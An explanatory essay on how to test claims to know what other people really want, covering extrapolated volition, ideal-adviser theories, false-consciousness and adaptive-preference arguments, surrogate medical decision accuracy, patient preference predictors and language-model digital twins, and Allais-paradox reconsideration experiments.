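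He gave the AI more freedom than he gave the politician. It could extrapolate to medium distance and sometimes further, though it would need stronger grounds to steer people towards something than to warn them away from it. A strong and consistent wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%, so agreement would not mean a simple majority. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop and call a programmer, or shut down, so that the attempt would fail visibly and safely.

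That precaution helps only when the AI can tell that it doesn't know the answer, so an AI that was confident and wrong would carry on. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the name was no guarantee, since someone could give it to a process that replaced Fred with a potted plant and read the waving of its leaves. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. But he thought that any good future would certainly contain something that would horrify us, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. If he was right, the judge's horror could be a sign of error or of moral progress, and he did not explain how the judge could tell which. The proposal therefore lacks the fifth part of a testable claim, an agreed result that would show it had gone wrong. Yudkowsky presented it as unfinished and wrote that he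 might abandon it within a year.

### Objections to ideal advisers

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach was unworkable. An adviser who compares lives has to know what each would be like for the person living it, but having some experiences makes others impossible. Sobel's later example was a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses a person might have, the adviser would have to experience each one as somebody who had never been kissed, and after one kiss she would no longer be that person. Reading a description would not be enough either. If she forgot each life before trying the next and recovered all the memories at the end, she would remember many lives while judging what each was worth to a person who had only one. Sobel also mentioned the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what else society offers. If we add that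 knowledge, we are no longer judging the same life. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's general point that the limitations an ideal adviser lacks help shape our capacity to value things.

Rosati (1995) asked how we can compare lives that would each change how we judge them. A woman who might enter a convent or go on the stage would probably approve of either life once she was living it. She could try to compare them from a neutral position, but it is unclear whose values she would use there. Norlin (1995), reviewing *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains that Rosati also held that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who has lived a thousand lives may no longer care about the same things. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati's related complaint that full-information theories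 identify a person with her current motives and so ignore her ideals about whom to become. He would count those ideals among her motives. The adviser could then draw on the woman's own ideals, though this won't help if some of them favor the convent and others the stage.

These objections are serious for claims about whole ways of life, such as Fourier's claim about the phalanx. They matter much less for the warehouse vote, because voters can compare a meal break with a pay rise without imagining becoming someone else. Despite the problem he had raised, Sobel thought in 2009 that informed-desire theories were the most plausible accounts of well-being available.

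David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) why improved wants should have any special authority. In a passage that Sobel quotes, he compared improving wants to changing a watch's batteries. We change the batteries because there is a correct time that the watch may fail to show. If the correct time were simply whatever the watch showed, we'd have no reason to change them. Likewise, if a person's wants make things good for her, it is unclear why we should improve them first. Enoch suspected that philosophers do so because the unimproved wants give answers they already believe are wrong.

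Sobel answers that an uninformed person often wants something that isn't available. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, and accurate information lets her want or reject the real one. He compares this to a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers can cleanse her palate between flavours, vary the order and run the test blind without having any view about which flavour she ought to prefer. Enoch had conceded that his objection doesn't defeat philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value, and Sobel counts Brandt and Railton among them.

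The ice cream test is hard to object to, but it justifies less than some claimants need. Information tells a person what she is choosing, but making her calmer, kinder or less selfish changes the person who is choosing, and we may have picked those changes because we like the result. The claimant at the warehouse should therefore set the conditions before anyone knows which ones favour the teams.

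Even impartial people may pick different conditions and get different answers. Suppose a mill hand reads Fourier, joins a circle of enthusiasts and only later hears how a colony failed. He may see the failure as a lesson in how to run the next colony. If he had heard about it first, he might never have joined. The order in which he learns the same facts could change what he wants. David Velleman raised a similar problem for Brandt in 1988, when he pointed out that the same facts can move people differently depending on whether they are presented in words, pictures or figures.

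We could let the mill hand choose his own conditions, but he may be undecided about those too. If we ask what he would choose after careful thought, we need to set conditions for that thought. His approval of the process afterwards isn't enough, since converts usually approve of whatever converted them. The problem gets worse as the extrapolation gets longer. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants success in hunting and to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about a mathematical game. If education turned the first into the second, it is doubtful that we would have discovered what the hunter-gatherer wanted all along.

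The usual reply is that reasonable procedures may produce much the same answer. A claimant can check this by trying several. If the warehouse workers choose the teams whichever speaker goes first, and whether they have a day or a month to think, the exact conditions matter little. If the majority changes with the order of the speakers, the workers may have no settled preference on reflection for anyone to know.

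### Theories that expect people to refuse

Some people who claim to know what others really want have a theory about why those others reject it. The Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács gave an example in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923). He defined class consciousness as the thoughts and feelings that people would have if they could fully grasp their situation, the interests arising from it and how it fits into society as a whole. He "imputed" this consciousness to the working class, saw the Communist Party as its bearer, and said that it was neither the sum nor the average of what individual workers thought.

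Lukács's definition resembles Railton's, since both men ask what people would think if they understood their position. Railton's Lonnie can drink some water and see whether he feels better, but Lukács gave no comparable way to test the thoughts he imputed to workers. If workers studied their situation and rejected communism, he could always say that they had not yet understood the whole. In a 1967 preface, he admitted that on his earlier account it would take a miracle for this imputed consciousness to turn into revolutionary action.

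Herbert Marcuse, a German-American philosopher, made a similar claim about prosperous consumers. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he called needs "false" when particular social interests impose them on people and they perpetuate toil, aggression, misery and injustice. He included most of the prevailing needs to relax, have fun and buy what advertisements recommend. He accepted that people can take real pleasure in satisfying them.

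Marcuse then conceded that the question of which needs are true or false "must be answered by the individuals themselves, but only in the last analysis", when they are free to give their own answer. He argued that the answer is not really theirs as long as others indoctrinate and manipulate them, but added that no tribunal could justly claim the right to decide for them. Alasdair MacIntyre asked in 1970 how Marcuse had acquired the right to say what other people's true needs were, and how he had escaped the indoctrination that affected everybody else. Marcuse's concession would be a good answer to MacIntyre if Marcuse had said how to recognise a person who is free enough to judge. If people become free only in a transformed society, nothing consumers say today could count against his claim about their needs.

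Steven Lukes came closer to a testable claim in *Power* (1974). He argued that the most effective power prevents conflict by shaping what people want, so that they accept their position because they think it natural or can't imagine an alternative. On his view, people's real interests are what they would choose under relative autonomy, and in particular when the powerful party is not influencing them. He proposed looking for evidence in times when that party's influence weakens. For instance, if low-caste Indians had truly accepted the caste system, it would be surprising that many converted to religions that promised equality when they had the chance.

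Lukes also used Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a clean-air law in 1949, but Gary, where one company, U.S. Steel, dominated, didn't pass one until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power had kept the issue off Gary's agenda without the company having to do much. Lukes thought it safe to assume that people would rather not be poisoned, provided that clean air didn't mean losing their jobs. The comparison with a similar town makes his explanation more plausible than simply saying that the people of Gary had been misled. It doesn't prove the explanation, since two towns can differ in many ways, and some residents may have had good reason to fear for their jobs.

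A theory can therefore explain refusal and still be open to test. Its defender has to say what is distorting people's answers, find people whom it affects less, predict that they will answer differently, and accept the result if they don't. A defender who makes no such prediction is in the position of the psychologist Alfred Adler. In 1919 Karl Popper described to him a child's case that Popper thought did not fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler, who had never seen the child, explained the case immediately and said he was sure because of his thousandfold experience. Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as part of that experience too.

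A refusal can't support a theory of false needs if an acceptance would have supported it too. Suppose we think the theory has a 30% chance of being true, and that people are equally likely to accept or refuse some proposal. If a refusal would raise the theory's chance to 40%, an acceptance must lower it to 20%, because probability theory requires our present estimate to equal the average of the two possible later ones. A claimant who says "of course they refused, which shows how deep the conditioning goes" should therefore have been ready to lose confidence if they had accepted.

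### Wants that have shrunk to fit

The most convincing cases of distorted wants involve people who have had very little. Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He counted a preference as adaptive only if it had changed without the person noticing, which excludes a Stoic who deliberately trains himself not to care about luxury.

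Elster also gave a way to tell adaptation from learning. Suppose a man who lives in the country prefers it, then moves to the city and comes to prefer that. If he moves back and prefers the country again, he is probably just getting used to wherever he lives. If he still prefers the city, he has probably learned something by living in both places. A claimant who suspects sour grapes can therefore predict that the want will change depending on which options are open. The test may miss some cases, since a person who has spent forty years without an option may need more than a few weeks to start wanting it.

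In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes meeting women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had been severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme brought them together to discuss their situation, they apparently felt no anger about it and did not consider their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they campaigned for clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. A survey of their complaints before the programme would have missed these problems.

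Nussbaum concluded that governments should not rely on people's existing preferences, and proposed a list of central capabilities that everyone should have, such as bodily health and control over one's environment. Her list is mainly a claim about what is good for people, so it can be right even if someone doesn't want an item on it. The women's later campaign is persuasive evidence of what they wanted, because they had learned facts about health that they could check for themselves. A critic could still say that the programme had taught them what to demand. It would help to know whether they kept demanding clean water after the organisers left, and whether they rejected any of the organisers' other ideas.

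Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) gives the fullest account of how an outsider should proceed. Khader defines a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, it formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we believe the person might change it after thinking about it and living in better conditions. The last condition ties the claim to something the person could do, which is to change the preference. Khader warned against assuming that someone with such a preference can't choose for herself. She wanted development workers who suspected such a preference to start a conversation, in which they might find that they had misunderstood.

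A woman who regularly gives her husband and sons most of the food and goes hungry herself may have come to believe she deserves less, as an outsider might assume. Or she may wrongly believe that women need very little food. She may be feeding the person whose wages support the family, or avoiding a beating. Or she may value her own health as much as anyone does but have no better option. These explanations call for different kinds of help, and she is the person most likely to know which is true.

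In the spirit of Khader's approach, the outsider would ask her what she gains by the arrangement, what she fears would happen if she stopped, and whether she would do the same if there were enough food for everyone. He would tell her what he knows about nutrition and listen to what she thinks he has missed. He should talk to her away from her husband and remember that she may say what she thinks an aid worker wants to hear. If she would eat more as soon as it was safe, her wants were not the problem. If she has the facts and a safe alternative and still gives the food away, he has lost his main reason for saying she really wants something else, though he may still think she ought to eat.

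## Testing predictions against people's own answers

Someone who claims to know what other people want should be able to predict how they will answer when nobody is pressing them. To test this, the claimant writes down a prediction for each person and gives it to a third party. Each person then answers without seeing the prediction or talking to the claimant, and the third party counts the matches. A claimant who thinks people's present answers are mistaken can take the same test, but must predict what they will say once they have the information and time they now lack.

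The count means little until we compare it with a *baseline*, a simple prediction that needs no special insight. Suppose 280 of the 400 warehouse workers vote for permanent teams, and a manager who says he knows them all well predicts 270 votes correctly. He scores 67.5%, but a stranger who wrote "teams" on every slip would have scored 70%. The judge should also choose the baseline in advance, because a critic who looks for one afterwards can usually find some simple rule that happened to do well.

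### Relatives who decide for patients

Medical researchers have run this test many times. When a patient is unconscious or too confused to decide, doctors often turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative. Under the substituted judgement standard, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen, even if the surrogate would choose differently. Relatives ought to be good at this, because many have known the patient for decades.

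Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, drew on a review of 16 studies. Researchers in those studies asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations where they could no longer decide, and separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. In one scenario, a stroke had left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine for months, with little chance of waking, and the question was whether doctors should try to revive the patient if his or her heart stopped. The studies used 151 scenarios, most of them about treatment to keep the patient alive, and produced 19,526 paired responses from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Several studies found that doctors did worse.

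Shalowitz and colleagues then tested whether a rule that used no information about the individual patient could predict as well as relatives did. They based the rule on surveys of Americans, including one in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will otherwise refuse it. On the scenarios that gave enough information to apply the rule, it was right 78.5% of the time and the relatives were right 78.4% of the time.

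The relatives probably did better here than in the full review because these scenarios were easier, with familiar subjects such as coma and resuscitation. The researchers also used some discretion in applying the rule, because many scenarios gave no numerical chance of recovery. In those cases, they had the rule predict refusal when the description sounded bad and acceptance when it sounded good. Knowing the patient gave relatives no measurable advantage over this rule, which anyone could apply to a stranger, but we can't assume that the rule would match relatives on the harder scenarios.

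Relatives and the rule scored equally, but they may have made different mistakes. The rule is always wrong about people who would want treatment even in a permanent coma. Relatives may recognise some of these people but make errors about patients with more ordinary wishes. If so, using both could work better than using either alone, provided somebody could tell when to trust the relatives and when to trust the rule.

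### Why knowing the patient helped so little

In the 16 studies, surrogates patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin whom state law would have appointed. Relatives who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who had not. Shalowitz and colleagues wrote that they did not know why relatives were so often wrong, and later work offers only partial explanations.

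One reason relatives mispredict a patient's wishes is that they assume the patient wants what they would want themselves. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, note that earlier researchers often found this. A surrogate chosen by the patient can make the same mistake as a next of kin, and patients may choose someone they love or who lives nearby, whether or not that person predicts well. Many would presumably choose the person the law would have appointed anyway.

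Conversations may fail because they are too vague. A daughter who once heard her father say he never wanted to be a vegetable still doesn't know whether he would want antibiotics for pneumonia in early dementia. Meier and colleagues report that discussion mainly makes relatives less likely to say they don't know. A relative who now guesses instead has become more confident, but not necessarily more accurate.

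But the evidence on discussion is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviews several relevant studies. In one from 1998, with 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had spoken in detail about end-of-life care. In another, with 2,750 pairs, discussion reduced uncertainty but not errors. In a small experiment with 14 pairs, all the relatives who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. Some relatives may therefore predict wrongly because they can't picture the illness.

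A reformer whose followers chose him, and who has spent years talking to them, has much the same credentials as these relatives, so he still needs to test his predictions against his followers' own answers.

### Agreement beyond chance

High scores are easy to get when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of answers agree beyond what chance would produce:

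kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 emergency patients who had not come in with a stroke, and the relative, partner or friend accompanying each one. In the first scenario, the patient has had a stroke and can take tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, or have no treatment. The interviewers asked the patient alone, then put the scenario to the companion in the same words. They also asked how certain the companion was that the patient had made the same choice.

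In 191 pairs both people said yes to the drug, and in one pair both said no. The other eight pairs disagreed, four in each direction, so agreement was 192 out of 200, or 96%. But 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of companions said yes. If we had matched companions with patients at random, both would have said yes about 95.06% of the time (0.975 × 0.975) and no about 0.06% of the time (0.025 × 0.025). Agreement by chance would therefore be 95.1%, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18.

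Someone who always answered "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time, more often than the companions were. Five patients would have refused the drug, and the companions identified only one of them.

Bryant and colleagues considered kappa misleading here because it can be very low even when people nearly always agree, a problem known as the "kappa paradox". They also calculated Gwet's AC1, which was 0.96. The two statistics differ so much because they estimate chance agreement differently. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, the AC1 estimate of chance agreement is very low, in this case about 4.9%.

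Which figure to use depends on what we want to know. The 96% agreement is reassuring for a hospital that wants to know whether companions would usually have chosen the treatment the patient wanted. But there is very little sign that companions knew anything about these patients beyond what they knew about patients in general. With only five refusals, the study could hardly have detected such knowledge if it existed.

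Patients' answers varied more in the other three scenarios. The table compares the companions' scores with the score from predicting the most common answer for every patient, calculated from the study's counts. The last column covers only the cases in which the companion predicted a different answer from the most common one.

| Choice after a stroke | Companions right | Most common answer right | Kappa | Companions right when they departed from it |
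|---|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 | 1 of 5 |
| tPA or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 | 2 of 11 |
| tPA or a trial with fixed 50:50 odds of each treatment | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 | 9 of 27 |
| tPA or a trial that shifts patients to the better treatment | 49% | 58% | −0.02 | 41 of 100 |

The most common answer did better than the companions every time. The comparison somewhat favors that answer, because nobody had to predict it in advance, which would have been hard in the last scenario. Some companions may also have answered for themselves, since they heard the same wording as the patients. Still, the last column shows why the companions did worse. With two options, departing from the most common answer improves a score only if the claimant is right more than half the times he does it. We should therefore judge a claim to special insight mainly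 on the cases where the claimant's prediction differs from the most common answer.

The companions' agreement with the patients fell from 96% in the first scenario to 49% in the last, while their average certainty fell only from 8.4 out of 10 to 7.5. They had some sense of which predictions were harder, but greatly underestimated how much harder they were.

### Couples who thought they knew

The Swiss study by Meier and colleagues tested confidence more directly, using answers that 667 people aged 50 and over gave in 2019 and 2020 to a survey their partners also took. The respondents rated how important 11 things, such as living without pain or choosing where to die, would be to their partner in the last six months of life. The researchers compared these ratings with the partners' own. More than 80% of respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but on average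 they matched only 5.1 of the 11 ratings exactly. Counting only whether they knew that their partner considered something important, the average was 8.6.

Respondents who said they knew their partner's wishes "very well" scored 0.66 points higher out of 11 than those who said they knew them not very well or not at all. Those who said "rather well" scored only 0.18 points higher, too small a difference to rule out chance. Confidence was therefore a weak guide to accuracy. It was a better guide on three questions about medical treatment, where the "very well" group scored 0.52 points higher out of 3. Part of that gap may exist because only these three questions offered the answer "I have no idea", which earned no points.

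Couples often did best on the questions where most people agreed. When asked whether their partner would forgo life-prolonging treatment if doctors thought recovery unlikely, 81.3% answered correctly. But 94.6% said they would forgo it themselves, so guessing that every partner would forgo it would have been right about 95% of the time. People disagreed more about choosing where to die, and 41.8% were wrong even about whether this choice mattered to their partner. Some couples may have filled in the questionnaires together, in which case they knew less about each other's wishes than these figures indicate.

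### Predicting a patient's wishes by computer

If a crude rule can match relatives, a more detailed one might beat them. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate an incapacitated patient's wishes from surveys of people with similar characteristics, such as age, education and religion. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues presented a first working version. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the same survey as Meier's couples to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One version used only demographic facts, another used information likely to appear in health records, and a third added details of the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners. The best was right for 70.6%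 of the people whose answers had not been used to train it.

Among Meier's respondents, 63.3% wanted resuscitation. If the proportion was similar in the larger sample, always predicting "yes" would have been right about 63% of the time, so the best model was perhaps seven percentage points more accurate than that.

Critics object that such models treat patients as members of groups. A woman's age and religion may help predict that she will refuse a breathing machine, but they may not be her reasons. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed to meet this objection with a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers would train it further on one patient's emails, blog posts, health records and answers to questionnaires. Doctors could then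 use this "digital psychological twin" to predict what the patient would want.

Nobody had built such a system when they proposed it. Their examples showed that language models could imitate a person's writing and arguments. One model, trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work, gave convincingly Dennett-like answers to new questions. But a model can do this and still fail to predict the person's medical choices.

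Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argued that the proposal faces a dilemma. She imagines Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and will be completely paralysed if life support saves her. If Alice had messaged a friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine, her family could read the message themselves and see when she wrote it and in what mood, so they wouldn't need the twin. If she had never written anything relevant, the twin would still produce an answer that might sound like her, but it would come from patterns in other people's writing.

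The evidence could also conflict if Alice spent years defending her church's opposition to withdrawing life support but recently confided her doubts to a friend. Marchegiani expects the twin to repeat the view Alice expressed most often. She prefers a search tool that finds Alice's own statements on both sides, shows their dates and sources, and leaves Alice's family and doctors to weigh them.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answered earlier critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, published a month before Marchegiani's paper, and some of their replies also apply to her argument. They say developers can adjust how much weight the model gives a patient's own material relative to its general training. They also suggest that the twin could support its predictions with evidence, such as an email in which a man wrote that he would never want to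 live as a friend's father did after a stroke. They think it unfair to demand certainty from the twin when relatives are so often wrong, and want experiments to settle whether the twin predicts better than relatives do.

The family would have to find the email to check it, which supports Marchegiani's case for a search tool. Her dilemma is less convincing when the evidence is scattered. Alice may never have mentioned life support, but she may have turned down several risky treatments, hated depending on others and spent every free weekend climbing. None of these facts shows for certain what she would choose, but together they might predict her choice better than her age or religion could. Marchegiani would say that the prediction still depended on how other people with those traits choose. That is a reason not to call it Alice's own decision, but the prediction might still be accurate.

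The search tool also needs testing, since relatives who had discussed treatment with the patient were often no more accurate than those who had not. Researchers could give some relatives the search results, others the twin's prediction and others only the most common answer, then compare each group's predictions with answers the patients sealed beforehand.

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, asked 15 people to train an AI agent to represent them in planning end-of-life care, and reported 86.7% agreement with the agent. Sealing predictions is important because people who see a prediction before giving their own answer may go along with it, much as people in the choice blindness experiments defended choices they had never made.

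Funer and Hempeler's *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) would put at least as much effort into helping people record their wishes while they still can as into inferring those wishes. A written directive is better evidence than a guess based on someone's emails, and it is a decision the patient made.

### Digital twins of survey respondents

Researchers have also tested similar twins on ordinary survey questions, whose answers are much easier to collect. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the twins reached a normalised accuracy of 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, or 0.86 when they also had the person's answers to other surveys. Twins that had only demographic facts reached 0.74, so only the gain of about nine points from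 the interview might count as insight into the individual. Accuracy on economic games was lower, at 0.66.

"Normalised" means that the researchers divided the twin's accuracy by the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again. In another dataset of 2,058 Americans, twins gave the right answer about 72% of the time. This became 88% after normalisation, which implies that people repeated only about 82% of their own answers. The correction is reasonable but easy to misread. Marchegiani wrote that Park's agents had inferred preferences correctly 84% of the time, but the published figure of about 85% is normalised, so the share of correct answers must have been lower.

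Other tests have been less encouraging. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a very large study, found that twins did only marginally better than generic AI personas. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models the background and earlier answers of people on a Dutch survey panel, then compared the models' predictions with the same people's later answers. This information helped the models reproduce the overall spread of answers, but they were still limited at predicting individuals' answers. With a tool like this, the warehouse's owner might learn roughly how many workers want teams, but not which ones. That could be enough to test a claim about the whole workforce, but not one about what a particular worker wants.

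A low average error can also make a twin look better tailored to a person than it is. Suppose most people score near 3 on a five-point scale of sociability. A model that gives everybody a 3 will have a small average error, but it won't distinguish very sociable people from very unsociable ones. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) therefore looked separately at people with unusually high or low scores on personality traits. Many of the models' predictions stayed close to what is typical of the population. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, though only for some traits. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the results may not hold for newer models.

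A twin may also fail because the model can't use the evidence it has. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 examples of a person's choices about which patient should receive a kidney, then tested them on that person's other choices. The examples improved the models' predictions little, if at all. A small neural network trained on the same examples was right 82.4% of the time, or 76.1% when people could also say they were undecided. The examples evidently contained enough information about the person, but the language models made little use of it.

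### Answers given in health

All these tests compare a prediction with what people say now, which may differ from what they would want later. Most of the patients in the surrogate studies were imagining illnesses they had never had. A woman who says at 60 that she would refuse a breathing machine may accept one at 75, when she is ill and has a grandchild she wants to see grow up. If her son had predicted her answer when she was 60, he would have passed the test even if she later changed her mind.

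*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review that found most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stay stable over time and as their health changes, but that about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably. Even healthy people can give answers that are hard to reconcile. Meier and colleagues mention people who reject life-prolonging treatment but still want resuscitation. Shalowitz and colleagues thought the 68% figure might be too high, because relatives may predict less accurately in a real emergency, when they are frightened and have to absorb unfamiliar medical facts.

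Earp and colleagues accept that no method can fully solve this problem. An incapacitated patient can't confirm a prediction, and many die without recovering. Illness may change those who do recover, so their answers may differ from what they would have said before it. Earp and colleagues would still compare predictions with the answers that people who can decide for themselves give to hypothetical scenarios, as the surrogate studies did. Where possible, they would also study people who are close to losing the ability to decide. Researchers would predict these patients' wishes using only material from before the loss, compare the predictions with what the patients said shortly before it, and ask again if they recovered. Earp and colleagues think this is better than giving up on prediction.

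## Asking people to reconsider their choices

A claimant whose predictions fail can reply that people's choices were mistakes, and that people would choose differently if they thought again. We can sometimes test this by showing people their choices, explaining the supposed mistake, and letting them choose again.

Economists have repeatedly asked people to reconsider their choices to test one of their own claims about what people want. Their standard theory of risky choice rests on a few basic rules, called axioms, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. People often break these rules. Defenders of the theory have said that people do so by mistake and would want to obey the rules on reflection. This claim is unusually easy to test, because anyone can see whether a set of choices breaks a rule, and experimenters can pay people according to what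 they choose.

### Savage and the Allais problem

At a conference in Paris in May 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais put some problems to Leonard Savage, an American statistician who was developing an axiomatic theory of choice. The best known asks for two choices, first between 1A and 1B and then between 2A and 2B. Each option pays according to which of 100 lottery tickets comes up:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
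|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2A | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 2B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose 1A because it makes them rich for certain. They then choose 2B because a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. According to The Big Questions' *The Noble Savage* (2010), more than half of Allais's respondents made both choices. Savage did too, in a version with prizes half as large.

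The pair of choices violates Savage's own sure-thing principle, which holds that if two options give the same result in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. Tickets 12–100 pay $1 million under both 1A and 1B, and nothing under both 2A and 2B. Weber explains in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* that the second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both, so the two choices are identical if you cover the last column of the table.

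The same conflict appears in expected utility theory, which gives each prize a value *u* and weights it by its probability. Someone who prefers 1A to 1B must have

u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m) + 0.01 u($0)

and subtracting 0.89 u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0).

Preferring 2B to 2A requires exactly the opposite inequality, so no set of values can produce both choices.

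Allais didn't think the choices were a mistake. Anyone who takes 1B and draws ticket 1 has given up a guaranteed fortune, whereas someone who takes 2B and wins nothing would probably have won nothing anyway. A person who values certainty, or dreads the regret of giving it up and losing, has a reason to treat the two choices differently.

Savage reconsidered his choices using a ticket table like this one. He decided that if one of the first eleven tickets came up, he would rather have the certain prize than the gamble, so he kept 1A and switched from 2B to 2A. In 1954 he wrote that he had "corrected an error". He compared himself to a man buying a car who is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because that seems small next to the price of the car. The man then realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay that much for a radio.

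The man has found that two of his judgements conflict, but the conflict doesn't show which one he should give up. He could decide that he has been too reluctant to spend money on radios. Savage could also have followed his principle by keeping 2B and switching to 1B.

In 2021, Franz Dietrich, Antonios Staras and Robert Sugden argued that Savage's reasoning was a legitimate way for him to revise his own preferences, but that it does not support behavioural scientists who want to identify and correct other people's errors. Savage started from a principle he accepted. An outsider would first have to find out whether the other person accepts it, and would still not know which of the two choices was the error.

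### Letting people choose their own principles

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people problems like Allais's, showed them an argument against whatever they had chosen, and asked them to choose again. Few changed their minds, and violating the independence principle remained the most common response. However, the sample was very small and no real money was at stake.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people which principles they wanted to follow. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw six axioms explained with coloured circles that stood for gambles. For each axiom, participants could have the experimenters apply it to a choice for them or make that choice themselves, and either decision could determine their pay. The experimenters also mixed in six "control axioms" that reversed the originals. One was that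 if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should get C rather than A.

Participants then made 33 choices between gambles, which the experimenters had selected to tempt them into breaking the axioms. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had picked and the gambles they had chosen. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither.

On average, about 85% of participants picked each axiom, compared with about 10% for each control. People who picked an axiom were no better at obeying it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't picked it, a difference that could be chance. When people's gambles conflicted with an axiom they had picked (468 cases), they changed the gambles to fit it 47% of the time and dropped the axiom 13% of the time. When the conflict was with a control (124 cases), they changed the gambles 20% of the time and dropped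 the rule 35% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, though they warned against generalising from a single experiment.

People left 37% of the conflicts between their choices and the axioms unresolved, and it is hard to know what they meant by that. Some were probably tired, since in a version of the experiment that charged people $1 to turn down a rule, the share of conflicts they left unresolved rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last. Someone who claims to know what people want shouldn't count unresolved conflicts for or against the claim.

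Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball found a similar tendency to revise in a survey of 596 Cornell students about imaginary retirement investments. They described the same investment decision in different ways, showed students where their answers conflicted, and let them reconsider, without mentioning any axiom. On average, the revised answers fitted the theory better, with an exception related to regret. A financial adviser who used the students' first answers to measure their willingness to take risks would have recorded some confusion along with their preferences.

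### Arguing against whatever people chose

Economists at the University of Osnabrück used Slovic and Tversky's method again, with 147 people and real money. At first, 60 broke the sure-thing principle and 87 obeyed it. Those who broke it then read Savage's argument, those who obeyed it read Allais's, and everyone chose again.

Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 now obeyed it. But 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it now broke it, 31 of them in the way Allais defended, so the number of people breaking the principle rose from 60 to 61.

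If the experimenters had argued only with the people who broke the principle, they would have persuaded 53% of them, and could have announced that most such people really want to follow it. A follower of Allais who argued only with the people who followed the principle would have persuaded more than a third of them. Both would have been misled by real evidence of people changing their minds after reflection.

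Some of this switching may have had nothing to do with the arguments, because people often answer differently when they see the same question twice. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 46% of those who had picked the rule "choose the same way every time" later broke it. The Osnabrück experiment had no group that chose again without reading anything.

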